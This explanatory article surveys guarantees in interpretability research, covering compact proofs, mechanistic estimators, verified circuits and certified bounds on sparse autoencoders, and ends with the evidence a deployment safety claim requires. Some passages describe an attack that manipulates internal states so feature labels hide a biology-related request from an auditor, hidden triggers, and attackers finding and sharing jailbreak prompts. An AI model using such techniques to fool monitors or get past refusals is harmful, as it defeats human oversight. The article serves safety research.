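| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Attention scores reduced to a simple approximation | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2^22 | 28.4% |
| Direct path reduced to a simple approximation | 2^21 | 63.3% |
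| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants that combine the shortcuts in different ways. They trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers.

There are about 10^36 possible sequences of 20 numbers, and checking them all by brute force would take about 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes at each length. It certified an accuracy of 94.1% on average for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20.

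The researchers measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the values that the program takes from the model without explaining them. Brute force leaves about a billion such values, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that use more understanding are thus shorter. Part of this relationship is built into the measure, since the program has to look up or compute every unexplained value.

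The link between how well an explanation fits a model and how tight the bound is gives better evidence that proofs can be used to grade explanations. Many sub-cubic proofs assume that attention scores vary along a single direction, the size of the number. Among the 151 models, those that fit this assumption better tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same kind. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the degree of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

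Across all the proof strategies, proofs that use more mechanistic understanding are shorter but have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that any compressed description of a network loses something unless the network is perfectly compressible. They take a low bound as a sign of a gap in the explanation.

All these models share one simple architecture and closely related tasks, so the pattern may not carry over to other networks.

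### What the certificate covers

The bound for four numbers covers every sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63, which is the whole set of inputs the model was built for. A proof about a language model would have to be limited to a much narrower domain and would not apply to prompts outside it.

An average-accuracy bound below 100% also leaves room for failures inside the domain. With a bound of 95.31%, about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences lack a guarantee, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The percentage alone doesn't show which inputs fail, so the failures could include the inputs that matter most.

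The program certifies the sequences group by group, so its intermediate results contain more information than the percentage. Gross and colleagues point out that this allows them to bound performance on any distribution over valid sequences, even one that an adversary chooses. The bound could still be useful for most distributions, but it is zero if the adversary submits only sequences that the program couldn't certify.

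The guarantee also treats the model's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues leave to later work the proof that rounding cannot change the result.

IIA tests the mechanism, but usually only on a sample of inputs. The certificate covers every input but bounds only the model's accuracy. The brute-force proof gives a perfectly tight bound without any explanation, so a tight bound alone is not evidence for a mechanism. A short proof of a tight bound is evidence, because such a proof is hard to construct if the explanation misses much of what the network does.

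Gross and colleagues proved bounds only on accuracy, but the theorem they use accepts any formally specified score. In principle, a proof could also cover the mechanism by scoring whether the network and the high-level model agree after a swap. For the four-number task, that proof would have to cover 64^8, or about 280 trillion, pairs of base and source inputs for each variable.

### Modular addition and group operations

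The first experiments left out MLP blocks, which most transformers have. An attention-only layer is convenient because its output splits into a few matrices that a program can compute in advance. The neurons in an MLP block apply a non-linear function, which prevents this split. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to a one-layer transformer with an MLP block trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Yip and colleagues took this up in 2024.

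Group operations offered a test of whether proofs can distinguish between rival explanations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as the possible ways of shuffling five cards, where one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe how two teams studying this kind of task produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and co-authors drew attention to the conflict in 2024 and used compact proofs to separate better explanations from worse ones. We should expect this to work, because the more an explanation leaves out, the more often a proof has to assume the worst case.

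Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four families of interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these standards into account. Their judgement isn't fully independent, since Jaburi contributed part of a proof to Gross and colleagues' work.

They also distinguish how well an explanation fits the data it was based on from how well it works on data that became available later, including data from a different distribution. A proof over a whole domain covers every input in it, so none is unseen. Outside that domain, only the proof strategy may carry over. It did when Gross and colleagues moved from 4 numbers to 20, though they still had to run the program on each new model's weights to get a bound.

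### Small errors that compound

Deeper networks pose a harder problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation typically describes the main pattern in a weight matrix and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. These remainders usually cancel out when the network multiplies its matrices, but a proof cannot assume that they do without a reason.

In the four-number model, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and vectors of 32 numbers pass from each matrix to the next. Suppose every entry in each matrix's remainder is either +0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in the product of the four remainders is then a sum over 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 paths, each of which contributes +0.0001 or −0.0001. The magnitude of this sum is typically about 0.018 if the signs are random, but 3.28 if all the contributions have the same sign.

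| Remainders multiplied | Terms in each sum | Typical size | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

Each multiplication shrinks the typical error but increases the worst-case error. The head's score rises by 1.24 from one number to the next, so an error of 0.018 hardly matters. But if two scores could each be wrong by 3.28, the gap between them could be wrong by 6.56, and the proof could not rule out that the head gives a higher score to a number five below the maximum than to the maximum itself.

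Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated the matrices one at a time. The bound on the error in the attention scores became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the certified accuracy was too low to be useful. Multiplying the matrices out removes the problem because the program can then use the signs, but it makes the proof longer.

They suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why the errors cancel. If so, compact worst-case proofs may become impossible for large networks even when the explanation is essentially correct. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

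### Estimates that give up proof

A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the four remainders above, the estimated error would be about zero, give or take 0.018. If someone then showed that all the signs line up, the estimate would change to 3.28. Such estimates are reasoned but can be wrong. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has been developing methods of this kind.

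Such an estimate still differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a rough argument from its weights puts its average output at 0. A researcher runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets a stricter standard for what it calls mechanistic estimates. By that standard, the estimate should be 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because the 100 results give no structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. If the network does always output 1, a short explanation of this should exist, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. An interchange score on a sample relies on an inference that this standard does not allow, from the input pairs that researchers ran to the pairs they didn't.

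Knowing the structure can also make rare events easy to estimate. The centre's example is a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling the failure directly would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, and multiplying the estimates gives 10^-18. This result depends on the conditions being independent. If they tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

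The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate as sampling with the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network that is about as long as the network's weights, and this explanation doesn't have to be human-readable. The estimator must answer questions about randomly chosen contexts, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

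In one version of the conjecture, a second algorithm writes the explanation while the network trains, using no more computation than the training itself. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives a reason for watching the training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network would work.

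### What the estimators have achieved

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of a particular MLP with random weights over Gaussian inputs, without running any input through it. The method describes the values in each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, and calculates each layer's description from the previous layer's. Tracking more orders of cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a more accurate estimate.

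They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, the method needs less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. The main experiments used a more common activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and layers of 256 units:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method against sampling with the same number of operations |
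|---|---|
| 2 | squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling when the method tracks four orders of cumulants |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current implementation, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, so the advantage in practice is smaller.

The method also did well on rare events. With a budget equal to about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Sampling with that budget is already worse than guessing zero at much higher probabilities.

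Trained networks remain the main gap. In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. The centre's announcement, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to part of the base case in a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder.

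The closest attempt described in the Alignment Research Center's account of its 2025 work concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last layer of weights is trained. The researchers had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it.

In the Alignment Research Center's later account, the author says that the centre has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. He writes that continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag". The centre has also spent little time on real data, such as the prompts users send to a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down. Work on anomaly detection based on mechanistic explanations is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

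Even a successful estimator would establish less than a proof. It could detect failures too rare to appear in a sample, but its result would be an average over a distribution that someone has to specify, and would depend on presumptions that could fail for the network being studied.

### Borrowing the idea of scale from physics

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme that still aims for a guarantee. They start from renormalisation, a set of techniques that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale without tracking its fine details. A typical step averages away the finest details and adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Physicists call quantities that grow over repeated steps relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. They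 can leave out the irrelevant ones and know that the error stays small.

Applied to networks, this would directly address compounding errors. In the table of remainders, the typical error shrinks with every multiplication, much as an irrelevant quantity does. A guarantee for a particular trained network would need a reason why its errors must shrink too. Greenspan and colleagues want tools that can bound the influence of discarded details, or at least diagnose when ignoring them is safe.

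The programme is a proposal, and no network yet has a guarantee of this kind. Physical systems have an obvious scale, such as distance or energy, but networks do not. Candidates for a network's scale include the amount of noise in an image generator, the length of context in a language model and the number of features in a sparse autoencoder. In a larger autoencoder, for example, a single "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and others. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a good scale may have to combine several of these candidates. They do not claim that networks satisfy the strict conditions of the physical theory.

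Hidden triggers would be a hard test for the programme, because a rare phrase is a fine detail of the input that can greatly change the output. Researchers who used ordinary text to choose which details to discard could remove the part of the network that responds to the phrase, much as the simplified bracket models lost something that the originals used on unfamiliar structures.

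## Formal verification over regions of inputs

A compact proof requires someone to turn an explanation of a network into a program that bounds its accuracy, whereas neural-network verifiers are general-purpose programs that work without one. A user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a kind of output to rule out, and the verifier tries to prove that no input in the set produces such an output. The set is usually a continuous region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. In 2026, two research groups applied verifiers to the claims of mechanistic interpretability.

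### How a verifier bounds a region

A verifier can pass the whole region through the network, one layer at a time. Verifiers often describe the region by its centre and a list of directions in which it extends. They can compute exactly how a linear layer, which only multiplies and adds, changes the centre and the directions. A non-linear activation function bends the region into a shape that no such list describes. The verifier therefore replaces the function with a straight line and adds an error margin wide enough to cover the difference between the two.

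A ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with zero. If its input is always positive or always negative in the region, the unit is linear there, so approximating it with a straight line adds no error. If the input x ranges from −1 to 1, the line x/2 + 0.25 approximates ReLU(x) within a margin of 0.25.

These margins compound with depth. Suppose a layer computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x, for x between −1 and 1. The two margins of 0.25 widen the output bound to between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further layer of this kind starts from the wider range and multiplies it by 1.5 again. After ten layers, the verifier's bound is −57.7 to 57.7, although the true range is still −1 to 1.

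Verifiers can recover accuracy by splitting the region. If the verifier treats x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases, both ReLU units are linear in each case and the bound is exact at every depth. In general, every unit whose input can change sign may need its own split, and n such units can produce 2^n cases. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all of them. In practice, verifiers return loose bounds or stop at a time limit. Any bound they prove holds for every input in the region, but a failure to prove one doesn't show that a bad input exists.

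### Circuits proved faithful around a few images

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to check whether a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. Verifiers normally take one network, so the method joins the full network to a copy in which every component outside the circuit has a constant value, such as zero. Both receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

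One circuit in the three-digit adder keeps unit A and the unit for z but sets unit B to zero. The full network's output exceeds the circuit's by the value of B, which is max(x + y − 9, 0). At x = 4 and y = 5, B is zero, so a test there finds no error. If x and y can each vary by 0.5 around that point, x + y − 9 ranges from −1 to 1, and the difference can reach 1. A verifier checking this region would therefore reject the circuit for any tolerance below 1.

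A second guarantee varies the values outside the circuit instead. The full network runs on one input and the circuit on another, and each component outside the circuit takes its value from the full network's run. The verifier covers every input in the region for the full network's run, whereas ordinary resample ablation tests only a sample of replacement inputs. The inputs to the circuit itself are still a few individual images.

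Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. Three recognize handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, respectively, and the fourth estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. The largest, for traffic signs, has about 270,000 weights. Their procedure starts with the full network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, proves that the remaining network stays within the tolerance. The comparison method follows the same steps but checks only the images themselves.

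They looked for a separate circuit for each group of three images. In the classification tasks, the three images belong to one class and the network classifies all of them correctly. The region is the set of images that differ from at least one of the three by no more than a fixed distance in every pixel. They took the distances from an annual competition for verifiers. If the distance is too small, the circuits are trivial, and if it is too large, the region contains unrealistic images.

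| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average circuit size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

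All the verified circuits hold throughout their regions because the procedure never removes a component without a proof. They are only 2 to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, so the guarantee adds little complexity. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but it checked only the three original images. A sampling method that also tried altered images would probably have found more robust circuits, though without a proof. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out before deciding whether a sampled circuit held.

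The second guarantee gave a similar gap. Only 33 to 63% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages stayed within the tolerance for every replacement value. The verified circuits all did, but the one for objects took 90 minutes and kept about 66 of the network's 72 filters on average, so it explains little about the network.

These proofs cover only inputs very close to three correctly classified images. In the classification tasks, they also bound only the difference between the circuit's and the network's scores for the correct class. A circuit could closely match the network's score for that class and still score another class higher, so the proofs do not guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same answer.

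A proof that a circuit matches a network on every input may not identify the network's mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It combines six components with "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The first component copies x2, the second copies x1, and the fourth computes the exclusive or of x1 and x2. The full network always outputs x2. The first component alone also outputs x2, as do the second and fourth together, because the exclusive or of x1 with the fourth component's output is x2. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, and neither works if any of its components is removed, but they compute x2 in different ways.

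Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit too large, since two components that cancel each other may be removable only as a pair. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the procedure requires both guarantees at once and any mixture of internal values from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The second condition is hard to meet because a later layer computes its values from an earlier one, so values that the two layers take on different inputs usually can't occur together on a single input.

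### Attacks on replacement networks

None of this reaches the size of a language model. Researchers who study language models often read features from a replacement network, because the model's own neurons respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal state from a small number of active features, and a transcoder does the same for the output of an MLP block. Each feature has a label, usually written by another language model based on the inputs that activate it. The labels describe the model's computation only as far as the replacement matches the model.

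*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how an attack could mislead a safety auditor who relies on feature labels. The example is a request to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B have biological labels such as mold growth and cellular processes. Ladner and Althoff collect the internal states that result from replacing another word in the sentence with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody". They then search the region between those states for the point that most suppresses the biological features. At that point, all four drop out of the top eight, and general features such as research methods and mathematical operations replace them.

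The attack finds an internal state in the region around the paraphrases, but there may be no sentence that produces it. The same is true of the main experiment, which covers five families of open models. It uses sentences containing a target word with many dictionary senses and paraphrases them at three levels. The mildest replaces one word before the target with a synonym, the next replaces all the content words before the target, and the strongest has a language model rephrase the sentence. For each sentence and layer, the researchers draw the smallest box that contains the internal states of all the paraphrases. They then search the box by gradient for the state whose 20 most active features differ most from those of the original sentence.

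They measure the overlap between the two sets of 20 as the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in both sets together. If s features are shared, this is s / (40 − s), so ten shared features give 0.33. The table shows the overlap in the worst layer:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
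| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The GPT-2 sparse autoencoder has the worst result in the table. There, an overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features survive, and an overlap of 0.05 means that about two do. GPT-2's transcoder is the most stable of the nine, so results for one kind of replacement network do not carry over to another, even on the same model.

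The true worst overlap in each box could be lower than the table shows, because the search may have missed a worse state. The worst overlap among real sentences could be higher, because the box also contains combinations of values that no paraphrase produces.

### A certified bound for each layer

A high overlap is not enough to make a replacement network trustworthy. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement in which the same few features are always active would have a perfect overlap, but an auditor would learn nothing from it. They therefore also bound the gap between the replacement and the part of the model it stands for, measured as the largest difference between the two outputs in any single coordinate over all states in the box.

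To estimate the worst gap between the original part and its replacement within the box, the method runs both side by side, subtracts one output from the other, and uses a verifier to bound the difference. For a sparse autoencoder, the "original part" passes the internal state along unchanged. The method repeats the query with different limits to find approximately the smallest one the verifier can prove. A gradient search finds a gap that certainly occurs somewhere in the box, so the true worst gap lies between that gap and the proven limit.

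In an early layer of GPT-2, the certified gap for the sparse autoencoder was below 1, about as much as the paraphrases themselves changed the internal state. The gap grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there allow a meaningful interpretation. The gradient search also found larger gaps in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth.

They then retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that also penalizes the size of the error region that a verifier computes. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%. The number of active features on an ordinary input fell from 74 to 14, so the lower bound did not come from using more features. The retrained autoencoder reconstructed ordinary inputs slightly less accurately.

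The remaining bound is still large. After retraining, the median was about 50, while the median box extends only 0.69 from its centre. The certificate therefore allows the autoencoder to be wrong by far more than the paraphrases move the state. The size of the improvement also depends on the region, as a second experiment with boxes of equal size shows:

| Distance from the centre to the edge of the box | Median certified bound, original autoencoder | Median certified bound, retrained |
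|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |

Retraining the autoencoder made the bound almost three times worse in the smallest boxes, where the original's accuracy on ordinary inputs matters most. An auditor would have to know how far real inputs stray before choosing between the original and retrained versions.

The verifier also calculates the exact range of each feature's pre-activation score over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20, and therefore active, if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score. After retraining, only two or three of the original top 20 features passed this test, slightly more than before.

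One possible reason is that the model's own behavior changes. GPT-2 changes its prediction of the next token on 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful replacement network should then show different features. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to this. But the prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, so either many features can change without affecting the next token or the test is too strict. It could be too strict because it lets each rival feature reach its highest score independently, though there may be no single state in which they all do.

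These certificates do not combine into a guarantee about the whole model. For that, the verifier would have to pass a region containing all paraphrases of a sentence through every layer, but the bounds become too loose on the way. Ladner and Althoff instead run a set of paraphrases through the model and draw a new box around the resulting states at each layer. The certificate for layer 6 covers every state in the layer 6 box, but nothing proves that a paraphrase outside the set will produce a state in that box.

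They propose to connect the layers by proving that every state in one block's box leads to a state in the next block's box. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, their boxes are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would contain the previous block's outputs more easily but would also make the certified gaps larger. They suggest spending more verification time or retraining parts of the model itself to be more robust.

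Each certificate covers only one layer, so the method applies to larger models. The largest was Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, and a typical check of one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop graphics card. But some designs are harder to bound. The sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B keeps the 32 highest of its 131,072 features at each token. With a single synonym, the verifier could not rule 5,336 features in or out of the top 32, and with a full rephrasing that number rose to 131,037. At layer 1, the median certified gap rose from 0.23 to 1.94, while the gap that gradient search found rose only from 0.06 to 0.19.

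Even if the certified gap is small, an auditor could miss an unsafe computation. Ladner and Althoff note that a replacement network with too few features may have none that represents it.

### Circuits that survive edits to their dataset

A guarantee can also cover the search that produced a circuit. The search uses a dataset of examples, and replacing a few of them with similar ones can lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) proves limits on this effect for any search method that returns a list of components.

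Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs, for instance 95%, include it. If more than that share exclude it, the procedure leaves it out as certainly not belonging. Otherwise, the procedure abstains and leaves the component out because its role is unclear.

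The proof rests on a simple observation about the deletions. Suppose someone replaces r examples in the dataset. In a share p^r of the runs, the random deletions remove all r of them, and those runs give the same result on the old and the new dataset. The share of runs that include a given component can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. A component included in more than a share τ of the runs keeps its majority as long as

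τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2. With p = 0.99, it holds up to r = 59.

Only the majority decision stays the same. With p = 0.6, replacing a single example could lower a component's share of the runs from 95% to 55%. The component would keep its majority, but the procedure would abstain on it and leave it out of the new circuit. Anani and colleagues state that the whole circuit remains unchanged, which this argument does not prove.

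A large r can also be less impressive than it looks. The language experiments used 100 prompts to find each circuit, so with p = 0.99 a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Replacing 59 prompts changes little because each run uses so few. In the vision experiments, with 50 images per class and p = 0.6, a run keeps about 20 images and the guarantee covers a single edit.

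Unlike the other two guarantees, this one does not limit the circuit's error on any input. Suppose someone searches for the adder's circuit using only examples with digits from 0 to 4. Unit B is always zero on these examples, so every run leaves it out, and the procedure certifies that B does not belong. The certificate remains valid if someone replaces one example with (7, 8, 6), which would reveal B's role. The result is stable under that replacement, but the circuit is still wrong on large digits.

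Anani and colleagues expect components that depend on accidental features of the dataset to be unstable, so leaving them out should give circuits that work better on shifted inputs. They tested this on ResNet-101, an image classifier, with a separate circuit for each of 100 classes. They found the circuits on ordinary photographs, then ran them on other image collections with everything outside the circuit set to zero.

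| Images | Full network's accuracy | Circuit from one search | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Natural photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, using 34% of the network's channels on ordinary photographs, compared with 70% for circuits from a single search. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did worse than the certified circuits, so the strict threshold improves on averaging alone.

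However, the accuracy figures do not show that the circuits explain the network. The circuit for crocodiles was tested only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7% of the time and its circuits 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of the images. Similarly, the name-completion circuit was more confident than GPT-2 small on prompts with repeated names.

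In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the certified circuits used 2 to 80% fewer connections than circuits from a single search, and they were as accurate or slightly more accurate on prompts with added distractions. On the hardest task, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit and 79% for the full model. The researchers chose p and τ for each task based on the accuracy they report, which probably favors their method somewhat.

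### What each guarantee varies

| Work | Held fixed | What varies | What the guarantee limits | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues, first guarantee | the network, the circuit and the values outside it | the pixels, within a small distance of three images | the difference between the circuit's output and the network's | about 270,000 weights |
| Hadad and colleagues, second guarantee | the network, the circuit and three images | the values outside the circuit | the same difference | about 270,000 weights |
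| Ladner and Althoff | one layer and its replacement | the internal state, within a box | the gap between the two outputs | 2.6 billion parameters, one layer at a time |
| Anani and colleagues | the network and the search method | up to r examples in the dataset | changes in which components belong to the circuit | 124 million parameters |

The sizes differ because each proof has to cover a different amount of the network. The first two guarantees pass a region through an entire network and its circuit at once, so looseness in the bounds accumulates across layers. The third starts again at each layer. The fourth never bounds what the network computes, and with stored intermediate results it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

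Regions of inputs are harder to define for text than for images, because a slightly altered pixel still gives a valid image, but there is nothing halfway between two words. A region around a prompt therefore has to be a region of the language model's internal states, most of which no prompt produces. A proof that covers the whole region would be valid for every prompt whose states fall inside it, but someone would also have to prove which prompts those are.

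## What a safety claim would need its evidence to cover

A proof about a region of internal states is useful to someone who has to trust a model only if the model's real prompts fall inside that region. Suppose a company wants to use a tested causal abstraction in its argument that a language model is safe to release. Let X be the behaviour the company worries about, such as explaining how to make a weapon. It could make any of these claims:

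- A mechanism claim: on a stated domain, the network computes its answer the way the high-level model describes.
- A rate claim: the model will rarely do X in deployment.
- A worst-case claim: the model will not do X on any input.

To support a claim about a model's mechanism, researchers need interchange tests whose base and source inputs come from the whole stated domain. They also need a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to that domain. Testing a random sample of inputs is enough only if the claim allows for rare failures.

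A rate claim requires tests drawn from the same distribution as the requests the model will receive, or from one that differs by a known amount. The company doesn't need to know the mechanism, because it can count how often X happens.

A worst-case claim requires a proof or an exhaustive check, and a definition of the claimed property that is precise enough to prove things about. "The network's score for this token stays below 5" is precise enough, but "the answer does not help anyone build a weapon" is not.

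A mechanism claim can support a rate claim. Suppose the high-level model never does X. Let q be the share of deployment inputs outside the stated domain, and let f be the share of inputs inside it on which the network's answer differs from the high-level model's. The network can then do X only on inputs of these two kinds, so

rate of X ≤ q + (1 − q) × f

If q is 1% and f is at most 3 in 10,000, the limit is 1.03%. Testing ten times as many inputs inside the domain lowers the limit only to 1.003%, while halving q lowers it to 0.53%. In this example, knowing how many real requests fall outside the domain matters far more than running more tests inside it.

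Researchers can measure f by comparing ordinary answers, without swapping any internal states. If the company only wants to know how often X happens on familiar inputs, counting is simpler and needs no explanation of the network. The explanation is useful for inputs that nobody can sample, where it may give a reason to expect the network to use the same algorithm, shorten a proof, or show that the network handles an input differently.

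### How many clean tests a deployment needs

Suppose X never occurred in 10,000 independent tests, and the model receives a million requests a day from the same distribution. By the zero-failure bound, the rate of X could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or about 300 occurrences a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% limit on the rate of X | Failures not excluded, at a million requests a day |
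|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | about 1 a year |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 2.7 years |

At one test per second, three billion tests would take 95 years, or 35 days on a thousand machines. That is expensive but possible for short prompts. Each test also needs a grader that can recognize X. If the grader catches only half of all failures, every limit in the table doubles.

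To show that the expected number of failures over a model's deployment is below one, the company needs about three times as many tests without a failure as the model will receive requests. An expected number of one still leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. To show that this chance is at most 1%, the company needs about 300 times as many tests as requests, which is about 110 billion tests for a model that handles a million requests a day for a year.

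Whether 300 failures a day are acceptable depends on what X is. They might be tolerable if the model misjudges a price, but not if it helps someone make a weapon.

### Why deployment inputs differ from test inputs

All of these figures assume that the tests and the requests come from the same distribution. This assumption fails most obviously when users search for failures. Suppose one in a million prompts of some kind gets past a model's refusals. Ordinary users who send a million such prompts a day would find a working one about once a day. An attacker who tries 10,000 random variants a day would need about 100 days to find one, and a thousand such attackers together would need between two and three hours. Once someone finds a working prompt, anyone can copy it. The failure rate then depends on how fast the prompt spreads, which no earlier test could have measured.

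Attackers can also learn from each attempt, so they will usually find a failure sooner than random guessing would. A rate claim about a model that people attack is therefore close to a worst-case claim, because it effectively has to hold on every input an attacker could find.

Long tasks cause a different problem. Language models increasingly work as agents that take many steps and use software tools. Suppose each test covers one step, and the tests put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate per step. An agent that takes 1,000 steps could then fail at least once in up to 26% of its tasks, if failures at different steps are independent. They may not be independent, because an early mistake stays in the context and influences later steps.

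OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment evaluations missed. They appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from the failures, and better results on those evaluations went along with safer behaviour in use. OpenAI concludes that an evaluation should match real deployment in both the distribution and the length of tasks. But an evaluation built from past failures covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

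The same concern applies to ordinary conversations. Anthropic researchers argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For instance, a model might respond well at first but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

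Interpretability research has the same gap, probably a wider one. Real answers run to many tokens, but Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that many mechanistic studies examine only the prediction of a single next token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed a loss of the positional signal after 10,000 tokens of filler, which shows that a mechanism can weaken when only the context length changes.

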